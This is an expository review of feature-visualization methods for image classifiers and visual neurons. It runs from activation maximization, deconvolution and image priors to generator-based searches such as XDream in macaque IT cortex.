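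DiMattina and Zhang note that many neurons in vision, hearing and touch respond more as contrast rises. A neuron can still prefer an intermediate orientation, because the theorem applies to stimuli described by the inputs themselves, such as pixel intensities, and rotating a line at a fixed contrast only moves the stimulus along the boundary. The theorem also does not guarantee a unique best stimulus.

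Image classifiers often break the theorem's conditions. A unit that replaces negative values with zero has a flat stretch, as the example did at $(-1, 0)$. The theorem still holds in a weaker form, since there is no stimulus from which every small change lowers the response. Width is a more serious problem. The first stage of the network in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) turns 150,528 pixel values into 290,400 numbers, so the theorem does not exclude an interior peak there.

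### From digits to cats

Erhan and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of network, a deep belief network and a stacked denoising autoencoder. Both learn one layer at a time without labels. The autoencoder learns to restore deliberately corrupted images. The training data were 2.5 million handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, and 100,000 patches of natural photographs, each 12 by 12 pixels.

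Most of the nine starts led to roughly the same picture, with similar activations. This surprised the researchers, because the activation of a third-layer unit is a complicated function of the image, and different starts would be expected to end on different local peaks. They concluded that either they had been consistently lucky or these units had close to a single peak. On the digits, some third-layer pictures looked like distorted digits, and on the photographs, the higher units' pictures included gratings and corners.

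They also fed the best picture for each unit to all the others. Each picture mostly excited its own unit, which at least rules out a generic pattern that excites everything. Looking past the first layer changed their opinion of the deep belief network trained on photographs. Its first-layer filters looked poor, and they might have dismissed it on that evidence, but its second layer had learned edge-like patterns and gratings.

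They acknowledged that they had no objective measure for comparing visualizations, so they compared activation maximization by eye with two alternatives. One fixed the unit as "on" in the deep belief network and generated images from the network. The average of these images almost always had the shape of a whole digit. The other added up the filters of the layer below, weighted by their connections to the unit, and seemed to find only parts of the pattern. Activation maximization gave the sharpest pictures. But when they enlarged the photographic patches to 20 by 20 pixels, different starting points no longer led to the same picture. They suspected that the method had worked because their images were so simple.

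In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) applied activation maximization to images of 200 by 200 pixels. They trained a nine-layer network with a billion connections for three days on 1,000 machines, using one unlabeled frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. They wanted to know whether training on many examples was enough to make a unit selective for a category such as faces, as the neurons in Desimone's survey seemed to be.

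They needed labels to find the unit that best detected faces, but used them only for testing. They measured how well each unit's activation separated 13,026 faces from about 24,000 other images. The best unit was right 81.7 per cent of the time, compared with 64.8 per cent for always answering "no face". In similar tests, the best unit for cat faces, which became the best-known result of the work, reached 74.8 per cent, only ten points above a constant answer. The best unit for human bodies reached 76.7 per cent.

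Le and colleagues then looked in two ways for what the face unit responded to most. They displayed the 48 test images that activated it most, and they computed an optimal image with its norm held at 1. Both the test images and the optimal image showed faces, and the optimal image for the cat unit showed a cat's face. They regarded the methods as complementary, since a search through real images can pick up noise and an optimization can get stuck on a local peak. The accuracy score shows that the face unit ranks most faces above most other things. An optimized image shows only what activates a unit most, so a unit whose optimal image is a convincing cat can still respond to many things that are not cats.

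A network trained with labels removes the need to hunt for the right unit, because its last layer has one unit per category. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a convolutional network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 ImageNet categories. They replaced the fixed norm with a penalty and maximized

$$S_c(x) - \lambda \lVert x \rVert^2,$$

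where $S_c$ is the score of category $c$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For the two-input unit this comes to the same thing: with $\lambda = 2.5$ the maximum is again at $(0.6, 0.8)$, and a smaller $\lambda$ allows a longer $x$ in the same direction. They started from a zero image, which for their network meant the average training photograph, and not from noise. The results were recognizable for several categories, with different aspects of the category's appearance crowded into one image.

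Simonyan and colleagues maximized a category's raw score, not its final probability. They also tried maximizing the probability, but the pictures were less clear. The network computes the probability by comparing the scores of all the categories, so an image can raise it by lowering the other scores. If two categories both score 2, each has a probability of 0.5. Lowering one score to $-3$ raises the other category's probability to 0.99, even though the image contains no more evidence for it. Nguyen and colleagues give the opposing argument in their 2019 survey. An image that maximizes the raw score for "hartebeest" is likely to excite the unit for "impala" as well, because the two antelopes look alike, so the picture may not show what is distinctive about either unit. Maximizing the probability is therefore better for finding what separates a unit from similar ones, though the raw score is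 better for finding what excites it.

### Deconvolution

Zeiler and Fergus objected that gradient ascent needs a careful choice of starting point and gives no information about a unit's invariances, the changes of stimulus that leave its response high. Their alternative, deconvolution, starts from a real photograph and traces one activation back to the pixels that produced it. It relies on max pooling, a step after some layers of many convolutional networks that divides each map of activations into small regions and passes on only the largest value in each.

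The photograph first goes through the network. At every pooling stage, the program records which position in each region held the largest value, and Zeiler and Fergus call these records switches. The program then picks one activation, sets all the others in that layer to zero, and works back down through the layers, repeating three operations.

- **Unpooling.** It puts each value back where the switch says the maximum was and fills the rest of the region with zeros. If a region held 1, 5, 2 and 0, with the 5 at the top right, whatever value comes down for that region goes to the top right.
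- **Rectification.** It replaces negative values with zero, because activations in the original network are never negative.
- **Filtering.** It applies the layer's filters in transposed form. On the way up, a unit multiplies a patch by its weights and adds the products. On the way down, its value multiplies each weight, and the result is added to the patch, so that every active unit draws a copy of its filter with a strength that depends on its value.

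At the input layer, deconvolution produces an image that resembles a small piece of the original photograph, with some structures strong and others missing. It does this in a single pass down the network, without optimization. The result depends on the photograph, which sets the switches, whereas activation maximization produces a picture of the unit that isn't tied to any particular photograph.

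The two methods are nevertheless closely related. Simonyan and colleagues showed that deconvolution performs the same calculation as the gradient in every type of layer except the rectification. There, the gradient lets a signal through where the unit was active in the forward pass, whereas deconvolution lets it through where the signal itself is positive. Deconvolution therefore gives nearly the gradient at one real image, which activation maximization would use for a single step.

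#### The nine strongest patches

To see how the inputs that excite a unit vary, Zeiler and Fergus took the nine strongest activations of each channel over ImageNet photographs that they had not used for training. They projected each activation back to pixels separately and printed the nine projections beside the image patches that produced them. These patches are top-activating examples, meaning the inputs from an existing dataset to which a unit responds most.

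Second-layer channels responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and third-layer channels to text and to textures such as mesh. Some fourth-layer channels responded to dogs' faces or birds' legs, and fifth-layer ones to whole objects in various poses. The nine patches for one fifth-layer channel seemed to have nothing in common, but the projections showed only the grass in the background, which is easy to miss when looking at the objects in the foreground.

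Zeiler and Fergus tested the projections by sliding a grey square over a photograph and recording a channel's activity. The activity fell sharply when the square covered the region that appeared in the projection, so the method finds the right region. The test also showed that one channel may reveal little about the whole network. In a photograph of a car, the strongest fifth-layer channel responded to the text on the car, but the network's classification depended most on the wheel.

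The display still shows only the patches that activate a unit most, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that all nine may come from just one of several kinds of image the unit responds to. *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields* (Kobayashi and Shouno, 2020) compares the sixteen top-activating patches for some channels with images made by activation maximization. The two approaches agreed well in an early layer. In higher layers, the patches looked inconsistent at first glance and their average revealed only broad tendencies, while the optimized images had more detail but varied with the optimization settings.

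#### How much of the picture comes from the photograph

Deconvolution pictures look much cleaner than raw gradients, but Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, found that the clarity came mostly from the photograph. Many people had taken it as a sign that the pictures showed what the network had learned. The paper compared deconvolution with the plain gradient and with guided backpropagation, a later method that combines their rules for rectification. The table gives the signal each method passes down through a single unit.

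| Unit's input on the way up | Signal coming down | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation recovers the input photograph even when the network's weights are random and it has learned nothing. Each filter that responds positively to a patch of the photograph resembles that patch a little and otherwise differs from it in random ways. Guided backpropagation adds up many of these filters with positive strengths, so the random differences cancel and the resemblance accumulates into a picture of the patch. The plain gradient keeps the negative signals too, so the resemblance also cancels and only noise remains. Deconvolution also gives noise in such a network unless the network has max pooling. With max pooling, the switches nearly always point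 to filters that responded positively, so deconvolution recovers the photograph too, though never perfectly.

Nie and colleagues confirmed this with a photograph of a tabby cat. When VGG-16, a standard image classifier, had random weights, deconvolution reproduced the photograph's fine detail. With trained weights it kept only some parts, such as edges, but these hardly depended on which category they traced back. Over 10,000 photographs, switching the category changed the deconvolution picture far less than it changed the gradient. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. This changed the gradient a great deal but hardly affected the deconvolution picture.

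These tests concern the category scores in the last layer, whereas Zeiler and Fergus mostly displayed channels in the middle of the network. The grey-square test still supports their claim about where in the photograph a channel's response comes from, and the nine patches that excite a channel most don't depend on how they are drawn. The fine detail inside each projection is much weaker evidence, since an untrained network can produce it too.

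### Unrecognizable images with high confidence

Activation maximization does not have this problem, because it can start from noise, with no photograph to copy. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed that it has a different one. They searched for images that networks trained on ImageNet or on handwritten digits would assign to a category with high confidence, using gradient ascent and evolutionary algorithms like those physiologists had used on shapes. Both methods could produce images that people found completely unrecognizable but that the networks labelled as familiar objects with 99.99 per cent confidence. One image that looked like television static was labelled "lion".

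The survey describes a similar case in CaffeNet. Plain gradient ascent on the "bell pepper" unit, starting from a random image, produces a fine, noisy pattern that the network classifies as a bell pepper but nobody would recognize as one. If the search starts from a photograph instead, changes too slight to notice can be enough to change the network's classification, for example from a school bus to an "ostrich".

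Gradient ascent on the pixels produces noise partly because an image has so many pixel values. Suppose that changing any one value by 1, on a scale of 0 to 255, changes the activation by only 0.01. CaffeNet takes 154,587 such values, and if each moves by 1 in the direction that raises the activation, the activation rises by about 1,546 as long as the slopes stay the same. No single change is visible, and nothing makes neighbouring pixels change together to form a shape. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, add that the gradient often has large components at high spatial frequencies, the finest detail in an image, while natural photographs consist mostly of coarser structure. They worked with more recent classifiers, including a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and still describe direct ascent on the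 pixels as producing noise.

The static is not a failure of the optimizer, because Erhan and colleagues constrained only an image's total contrast, and static can meet that limit as easily as a photograph can. If the static activates the unit more than any photograph of a lion does, it is the better solution to their problem. A further constraint that keeps the image within a chosen class, such as images that look natural, is called an image prior.

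## How constraints make optimized images look natural

The norm penalty that Simonyan and colleagues used is one case of a general objective. A researcher chooses a function $R(x)$, the regularizer, that is large for unwanted images, and computes

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; f(x) - \lambda R(x).$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much activation the search gives up for a more acceptable image. At $\lambda = 0$, the search maximizes the unit's activation with no constraint on the image. If $\lambda$ is very large, the regularizer determines the image almost entirely, so every unit gets nearly the same picture.

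A regularizer encodes an assumption about which images are likely. Maximizing $f(x) - \lambda R(x)$ gives the same image as maximizing the product of $e^{f(x)}$ and $e^{-\lambda R(x)}$, and the second factor acts as a probability that falls as $R$ grows. Nguyen and colleagues interpret all of these methods this way. With no regularizer, every grid of pixels is equally likely, including television static. The norm penalty corresponds to a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution centred on the average photograph. It treats each pixel separately, so a face and the same pixels in shuffled order get about the same penalty.

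### Smoothing

Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi used total variation as a regularizer. It adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Suppose half the pixels in an 8-by-8 image are 1 and half are 0. If they form a checkerboard, all 112 pairs of neighbours differ, so the total variation is 112. If the left half is 1 and the right half is 0, the image has the same norm, but only 8 pairs differ, so the total variation is 8. The penalty therefore discourages speckle much more than large, even patches with outlines. It also discourages fine texture, such as fur or mesh, that a unit may respond to.

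In 2015 Jason Yosinski and colleagues blurred the image slightly at every step instead. The update becomes

$$x \leftarrow r(x) + \eta\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x},$$

where $r$ is the blur. Because $r$ does not have to come from a penalty with a gradient, it can be any operation on the image. Yosinski's group also used clipping, which sets a pixel to zero if it is faint or contributes little to the activation.

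Blurring at every step has a stronger effect than a single blur at the end. Suppose the blur replaces each pixel in a row with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. It completely removes stripes one pixel wide, so the image contains only the stripes added by the latest step. A wave 16 pixels long keeps 96 per cent of its height at each blur, and successive steps build it up to about 26 times what one step adds. Coarse structure therefore dominates the image unless the gradient is much stronger for fine detail.

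Blurring also softens edges, which Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) describe as a drawback in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. One remedy is a bilateral filter, which preserves edges by averaging only pixels of similar colour. Another is to blur the gradient instead of the image, so that fine detail can still appear if the gradient keeps pushing the image towards it.

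Smoothing affects only the relation between nearby pixels. A smoothed image for CaffeNet's "bell pepper" unit can contain several scattered pieces of pepper but no whole one. Nguyen and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. The network may have learned only local signs of a pepper, such as shiny green skin, or adding another piece may be easier than assembling a whole pepper when the search changes individual pixels.

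### Small transformations and a change of coordinates

Static excites a unit because every pixel lines up with the network's weights, and a small shift destroys the alignment. For example, a unit with weights 1, −1, 1, −1 along a row gives 4 for the input 1, −1, 1, −1, but −4 when the same stripes move by one pixel, for an average of 0. If the search shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random before each step, it maximizes the average activation over these versions, and patterns that depend on exact alignment no longer help. The resulting image is misleading if the unit detects fine stripes at an exact position.

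Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert combined such transformations with a Fourier parameterization in 2017. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad to very fine. Instead of pixel values, the search adjusts a number $z$ for each wave. Each $z$ is multiplied by a weight $w$, which is larger for broad waves, to build the image. A step then changes each wave in proportion to $w^2$. If $w$ halves whenever the frequency doubles, a wave of eight times the frequency changes 64 times less for the same slope. As long as no weight is zero, every image remains possible, but coarse structure appears first.

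Combining a boost to low frequencies with about a dozen image transformations worked on networks such as VGG. Fel and colleagues found that it fails on more recent classifiers, however many transformations they applied. They used a vision transformer to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, then averaged the strength of each frequency across the images. The images had much more energy in the high frequencies than photographs do. They suspect that in very deep models, boosting low frequencies only delays the appearance of fine detail.

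### Fixing the strength of every wave

Fel and colleagues replaced the boost with a hard constraint in a method called MACO. They write each wave as $z = r e^{i\varphi}$, where the magnitude $r$ is the wave's strength and the phase $\varphi$ determines where its crests fall. They fix $r$ at its average over ImageNet photographs and optimize only $\varphi$. This halves the number of variables and removes $\lambda$. They chose to optimize phase because experiments on human vision show that people recognize objects mainly from phase.

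MACO fixes the magnitude at each frequency, which also fixes the image's total contrast, because the squared magnitudes add up to the squared norm, apart from a constant factor. It keeps the limit on the norm that Erhan and colleagues set in 2009 and adds a rule for dividing the contrast between coarse and fine detail. This rule excludes static, which spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, but still allows cloudy patterns and repeated pieces of an object. It also excludes some images that a unit may prefer, such as clean gratings, which are a natural preferred stimulus for units in early layers but have nearly all their energy at one frequency.

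Fel and colleagues used MACO and the Fourier method to make images for 500 categories with each of three recent classifiers, then tested the images on six other classifiers. These recognized the intended category in 48 to 97 per cent of the MACO images, depending on the pair of classifiers, and in 20 to 64 per cent of the Fourier images. MACO did better in all 18 pairs. The researchers then removed parts of each method to see what they contributed on one of the classifiers, FlexiViT. FID, in the last column, measures how far a set of images is from real photographs as another network represents them, and lower is closer.

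| Method | Transformations | Category score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | Random crop and noise | 5.05 | 208.1 |
| MACO | None | 11.7 | 324.5 |
| Fourier | Ten kinds | 3.22 | 259.0 |
| Fourier | None | 12.4 | 312.5 |

Fel and colleagues conclude that images close to natural ones do not necessarily maximize a unit's activation. The table also shows that the transformations account for most of the improvement in FID and reduce each method's score by more than half. Without transformations, the fixed magnitude lowers the score by only 6 per cent and brings the images no closer to photographs by this measure.

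A fixed magnitude can also be too strict. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) introduced a method that starts from a photograph and changes it to bring out what a unit responds to in it. Fixing the magnitude at that of the starting photograph gave noisier images with less contrast than the Fourier method did, so the paper used the Fourier method for InceptionV1.

A natural spectrum also doesn't help if the chosen units don't correspond to anything one picture can show. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) used MACO to visualize the six units that contributed most to a classification, then checked whether the classifier put the resulting image in the same category. It did so 92 per cent of the time for a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, but only 11 per cent for a vision transformer. They then trained a sparse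 autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. When they visualized the six most important of these features instead, the rate rose to 99 per cent for the transformer but fell to 83 per cent for the ResNet-50.

### Matching the activations of real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) searches for an image that produces the same distribution of activations inside the network as real images do, instead of maximizing an activation.

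1. Choose reference images. For a category unit, these are random photographs of the category. For a unit in a middle layer, they are the photograph patches that excite it most.
2. Run them through the network and record each channel's activations at every position, in a few layers.
3. Run the generated image through and sort its activations in each channel from smallest to largest. Do the same with the reference activations.
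4. Change the image to reduce the squared differences between the two sorted lists.

A channel with four positions might have activations of 0, 0, 1 and 5 for a real image, sorted from lowest to highest. A generated image with the same motif repeated everywhere might give 4, 5, 5 and 6. The differences are 4, 5, 4 and 1, and their average square is 14.5. A generated image with one strong patch and the same four activations as the real image gives a difference of zero, wherever the patch lies. The method therefore discourages repetition but does not dictate the layout. For units in middle layers, it also weights each activation by its contribution to the target unit. Without this weighting, grass that appears behind many birds would turn up in the picture of a unit that detects beaks.

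CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, recognized the category in 66.6 per cent of the VITAL images made for a ResNet-50, compared with 12.9 per cent for MACO, 6.7 per cent for the Fourier method and 69.1 per cent for real photographs. For one vision transformer, CLIP recognized the VITAL images more often than the photographs, at 68.2 per cent against 64.8 per cent. VITAL takes about 40 seconds per image, or two to three minutes for a unit in a middle layer, while MACO takes under half a minute.

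Some of the gap may reflect how the group ran the older methods. The ResNet-50 correctly classified only 29 per cent of the MACO images made for it, yet other classifiers recognized 82 to 97 per cent of the MACO images that Fel and colleagues made for a related network. The two groups used different image sizes, 224 and 512 pixels.

A more basic objection is that the reference photographs partly determine what the optimized image looks like. If they show a dog breed, the image will tend to resemble that breed. A good CLIP score shows this resemblance, but it does not show that the classifier relies on everything in the image. Deconvolution had a similar weakness. VITAL is partly protected because it compares only activations, so whatever the network discards before the first matched layer cannot influence the result.

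### Image generators

An image generator restricts the search to pictures that another network can produce. Nguyen and his co-workers trained one in 2016 to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from a latent code of 4,096 numbers, which are the activations of a late layer of CaffeNet. Part of the training rewarded the generator $G$ for realistic output. The search then looks for the best code $h$:

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \; f(G(h)) - R(h).$$

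The gradient passes back through the unit's network and then through the generator to the code $h$. The code has about 38 times fewer values than CaffeNet's input image (154,587), and changing one value in the code alters many pixels together. A mild penalty on $h$ and limits on its values keep it in the range that the generator can handle. Neuroscientists later used such generators to search for images that excite living neurons.

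The generator's images have natural colours and whole objects, which makes the bell pepper question harder to answer. A generator that has learned to produce whole peppers may supply one even if the unit needs only a patch of green skin. Nguyen and colleagues accept that a strong prior can mislead, but they report two cases where the images revealed something true about the network that such a prior could have hidden. In the first, they trained a classifier on photographs with the colour channels swapped, and the generator produced images with the swapped colours even though it had learned from normal photographs. In the second, they searched for images that would make a captioning network describe a bird sitting on a branch, and got branches with no bird. When they erased the bird from a real photograph, the network's caption still included one.

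More recent work uses diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image in many small steps, often guided by a written prompt. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for the prompt. A language model fills in the blanks in a sentence such as "a picture of a … with … and …", and the diffusion model Stable Diffusion makes the image. The gradient of the unit's activation then adjusts a vector that steers the choice of words. The signal that reached this vector was too weak to guide the search, so the researchers added a second objective that favours words that worked well earlier. The method produces both a sentence and a picture in about ten minutes per category.

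DEXTER's images score highest, at 0.94, on a measure that uses CLIP to compare how close an image is to "Good photo" and to "Bad photo". Yosinski's method scores 0.37, Mahendran and Vedaldi's 0.82 and the 2016 generator 0.74. Much of DEXTER's score is due to Stable Diffusion, which makes good photographs whichever unit is being maximized. A better test is how often the images activate the intended category. Carnemolla and colleagues made 100 images for each of 30 categories, and on average 75 of DEXTER's images activated the intended category, compared with 65 of those made by typing only the category's name.

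Nearly all of the gain was in the 15 categories for which the classifier relies mostly on incidental features. For example, none of the five strongest features for "dog sled" includes a sled. In these categories, DEXTER raised the number from 43 to 63. In the other 15, where the classifier uses the object itself, the numbers were 88 and 86. The search over prompts is therefore most useful when the category's name poorly describes what the classifier detects.

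### Sampling instead of maximizing

Words are a narrow channel for describing a unit, and some units respond to patterns that have no name. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, keep the diffusion model but remove the prompt, and they replace the single best image with a distribution. Let $p$ be the distribution of natural images. They look for the distribution $q$ that is closest to $p$ among those whose average activation is at least a chosen level. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(q/p)$ over images drawn from $q$. The solution is

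$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta f(x)},$$

where $\beta$ rises with the level. Each natural image keeps its own probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with the activation.

To see what $\beta$ does, suppose 90 per cent of natural images give an activation of 0, 9 per cent give 2 and 1 per cent give 4. Suppose also that static gives 10 but has a probability of one in a trillion.

| $\beta$ | Activation 0 | Activation 2 | Activation 4 | Static (activation 10) |
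|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | about 0 |
| 1 | 43% | 32% | 26% | about 0 |
| 2 | 3% | 14% | 84% | about 0 |
| 4 | about 0 | 0.1% | 27% | 73% |

Moderate weights on activation favour natural images that excite the unit, but high weights produce static, even though static is improbable as a natural image. Regularized activation maximization also has to balance activation against naturalness, but it returns only the peak of a distribution, its most probable image, which Zhou and colleagues argue can be untypical. For example, the most probable image under the Gaussian prior behind the norm penalty is the average photograph, a featureless blur unlike real photographs.

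To draw samples from $q$, Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model in place of $p$. At each step they estimate the finished image, compute the gradient of the activation there, and shift the image along it. They tested the method on 100 features extracted from DINOv3, a vision network, and tuned each competing method to reach a similar activation, which makes the comparison fairer than most. Their images scored 0.58 on an automatic measure of image quality, compared with 0.42 for MACO and 0.33 for DiffExplainer, a predecessor of DEXTER. On a second measure the images scored 6.78, well above MACO's 4.49 but only slightly above DiffExplainer's 6.75. Sampling is slower than the optimization methods and needs more memory.

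### Clarity against faithfulness

Fel and colleagues refuse to use generators because they think nobody can separate the unit's contribution to an image from the generator's. An experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows how large the generator's contribution can be. They sampled images for one feature while steering them increasingly strongly towards a fixed text prompt. The feature's activation stayed between 16 and 18, but the content of the images changed substantially. Many different images can therefore excite a unit about equally, and something other than the unit determines which of them people see.

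Defenders of strong priors can reply that an illegible image explains nothing, and that a network trained on photographs is best understood through pictures like those it learned from. Zhou and colleagues take this position, though they concede that a natural-image prior may miss unnatural patterns that affect the network's responses. Fel and colleagues concede the same about their own weaker constraint. An image may have to depart from a natural spectrum to reveal a spurious feature. Whether clearer pictures help people predict a unit's behaviour is a separate question that needs experiments with human readers.

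Some neuroscientists omit the prior. Khosla and Wehbe (2026), in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, trained networks from scratch to predict fMRI activity in four regions of the human visual cortex known for their responses to faces, bodies, written words and places. Starting from noise, they then computed the image that maximizes the predicted response of single voxels, the small blocks of tissue in which fMRI measures activity. They used no natural-image constraint because a constrained image "may not be truly faithful to the model", and they accepted that the results might be unrecognizable.

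The images were still structured. Those for voxels in the face region contained overlapping large and small circles that resembled faces, those for the word region had strokes like letters, and those for the place region had rectangles like windows. The networks' design may explain why the images did not fill with static. They have only eight convolutional layers and average neighbouring values after every second one, which discards fine detail. The people who judged the images face-like knew what the region was supposed to do, but Khosla and Wehbe had independent support for the judgement, because the parts of real photographs that most excited the modelled voxels were mostly heads.

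They also trained a network for the face region without any images of people. Heads still matched the voxels' responses better than any other category, though less closely than before. The optimized images, however, now showed concentric circles. This agrees with earlier findings that the region responds strongly to concentric gratings. An image generator trained on photographs would probably have turned the circles into a face or some round object.

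## Searching for a neuron's preferred image with an image generator

A program can alter an image generator's latent code without any information about the neuron being tested. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) used this approach in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* to search for the preferred images of neurons in awake macaques. They used the generator that Nguyen and his co-workers had used on network units, but replaced gradient ascent with a genetic algorithm. They named the method XDream, after DeepDream, a Google program that exaggerates the patterns a network detects in a picture. Earlier genetic searches in IT had evolved shapes from lists of numbers that experimenters drew up, whereas XDream evolves the generator's latent code, which consists of 4,096 numbers with no assigned meanings.

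### How one generation leads to the next

The monkey earns drops of water or juice for keeping its eyes on a small spot. Each generation has 40 codes, and those in the first generation produce blurry grey textures. The generator turns each code into a colour picture, which the screen shows once for a tenth of a second, followed by a blank of 100 to 200 milliseconds. The code's score is the neuron's firing rate between 70 and 200 milliseconds after the picture appears, minus its rate in the first 60 milliseconds, before the neuron has had time to react.

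The program converts each score into $z$, the number of standard deviations above or below the generation's average, and picks parents with probability proportional to $e^{0.5z}$. A code two standard deviations above average is only 2.7 times as likely to become a parent as an average one, which keeps a code from dominating the next generation because of a chance burst of spikes. The ten best codes go into the next generation unchanged, and the other 30 are children. Each child takes three quarters of its numbers from one parent and a quarter from the other, and then each number has a one in four chance of a small random change.

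The longest searches ran for 250 generations and took one to three hours, depending on how long the monkey would fixate. With 30 new codes per generation, these searches produced about 7,500 different pictures. Ponce and colleagues also mixed 40 presentations of fixed reference images, including faces, body parts, places and line drawings, into every generation. If the neuron's response rises for the evolving pictures but not for the reference images, the pictures have improved and the neuron has not simply become more active.

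The program uses only one number per picture, the neuron's response, so it needs no gradient or model of the neuron. It can select among pictures only if the responses differ, and the generator's pictures are more likely than random dots to produce different responses because they contain edges, surfaces and textures from the first generation.

### What neurons in IT evolved

Ponce and colleagues ran 46 searches in IT in six monkeys, each time recording from either a single neuron or a small group that one electrode could not separate. The response to the evolving pictures rose significantly in 45 of the searches, by an average of 25 to 84 spikes per second depending on the animal. The response to the reference images stayed level or fell slightly.

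One neuron in posterior IT at first responded more to the reference images than to the textures. Over 210 generations, its response to the evolving pictures rose by about 51 spikes per second, while its response to the reference images fell by about 15. The final picture showed a brown object on a plain background, topped by a smaller, rounded pink and brown region with several dark spots. Searches on two other days produced similar but not identical pictures. When the group later showed the neuron 2,550 natural images, five of the ten that excited it most showed the head and torso of a monkey. The evolved picture has only the colours and rough layout of a monkey.

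Evolved pictures outperformed natural images less consistently than the rise in firing suggests. The strongest response to an evolved picture was reliably higher than the strongest response to a reference image in 24 of the 46 searches and reliably lower in one. The other 21 showed no reliable difference. One site responded slightly more, by about four spikes per second, to photographs of an animal-care worker whom the monkey saw every day in the same mask and gown. The site's evolved pictures somewhat resembled this person.

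The result also depends on how good the reference images are. Rose and colleagues, who later ran about 250 searches with the same generator, chose reference images that already excited each site strongly. In V1/V2, the final images evoked stronger responses than the reference images in 97 per cent of searches in one monkey and 89 per cent in the other, but in IT the figures were only 61 and 55 per cent. The searches were also slower in IT, where the response took about 17 generations to reach half its final level, compared with 10 to 12 in V1/V2.

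Ponce and colleagues checked the method in V1, where they could measure a site's orientation preference separately. They ran six searches at four sites in a seventh monkey and compared the orientations in the part of the evolved picture that lay inside the receptive field with the site's responses to gratings. The average correlation was 0.59, compared with 0.01 when they shuffled the data.

They also tested whether an evolved picture predicts how a neuron will respond to new photographs. They ranked a large collection of photographs by their similarity to the evolved picture in a late layer of AlexNet, the network on which CaffeNet is based. Then they recorded the same neurons' responses to the ten most similar photographs, ten from the middle of the ranking and the ten least similar. Responses fell from the most similar group to the least similar, and on average the evolved pictures evoked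 stronger responses than any of these photographs did. An evolved picture can therefore help predict a neuron's responses to ordinary images, even when no one can say what the picture depicts.

### Tests on network units

With a network unit, unlike a biological neuron, researchers can easily check whether the search has beaten a million photographs. For the goldfish unit whose best ImageNet photograph gave an activation of 40.55, Xiao and Kreiman ran XDream for 10,000 presentations and produced a picture that gave 72.42. They repeated the search for 100 units in each of four layers of seven networks. In 26 of the 28 layers, the evolved pictures produced significantly stronger activations than the best of the 1.4 million photographs. The exceptions were the early layers of two networks from the Inception family.

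Those units gave the same activation every time. To imitate a neuron's variable responses, Xiao and Kreiman drew each spike count at random from a Poisson distribution whose average was the unit's activation, scaled so that a good photograph produced about 20 spikes. The standard deviation of a Poisson distribution is the square root of its average, so here it was about 4.5. XDream's images still activated units more strongly than random photographs did in four of the five layers tested, and more strongly than the best ImageNet photograph in two. When a good photograph produced only five spikes, XDream's images still did better than every ImageNet photograph for about half the units, except in the last layer.

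Noise also changed which search algorithm worked best. Xiao and Kreiman tried a method that estimates the gradient by comparing pairs of codes on opposite sides of the current one, much as Alopex compares successive stimuli. It did better than the genetic algorithm in the late layers when there was no noise, but with noise it did worse in every layer and often failed to find a good picture.

The choice of generator seemed to matter little. In 2019, Xiao and Kreiman compared eight generators, each trained to reconstruct photographs from a different layer of CaffeNet. Most generators built on the middle and late layers did about equally well, and better than those built on early layers. When the target unit was in an early layer, almost any generator was good enough. A generator trained on photographs of scenes also worked for networks trained on objects, and vice versa.

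But all eight generators came from one family and had learned from the features of one network. Xiao and Kreiman suggested that such generators might suit network units unusually well, because different networks learn similar features. They proposed testing this with BigGAN, a quite different kind of generator.

### Face neurons and pictures that are not faces

Many face neurons also respond to clocks, fruit and single eyes. In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features* (2022), Bardon, Xiao and colleagues therefore asked whether face neurons are selective for faces themselves or for visual features that faces happen to have. They evolved pictures for face neurons and for other neurons and asked people to assess the pictures. They also showed these people ten photographs of faces, 50 of objects from ten other categories, and stylized versions of both.

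Bardon and colleagues report that people consistently judged the evolved pictures to be distinct from real faces, and rated pictures evolved for face neurons as only slightly more similar to faces than pictures evolved for other neurons. Among natural images, the ones that people rated as more face-like also excited the face neurons more, but the evolved pictures evoked strong responses despite their low ratings. The researchers concluded that face neurons are better described as tuned to visual features than to a category.

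The generator complicates this conclusion because it rarely produces a whole, realistic object of any kind, so a low rating partly reflects its limitations. Even so, a picture that people do not take for a face can excite a face neuron strongly.

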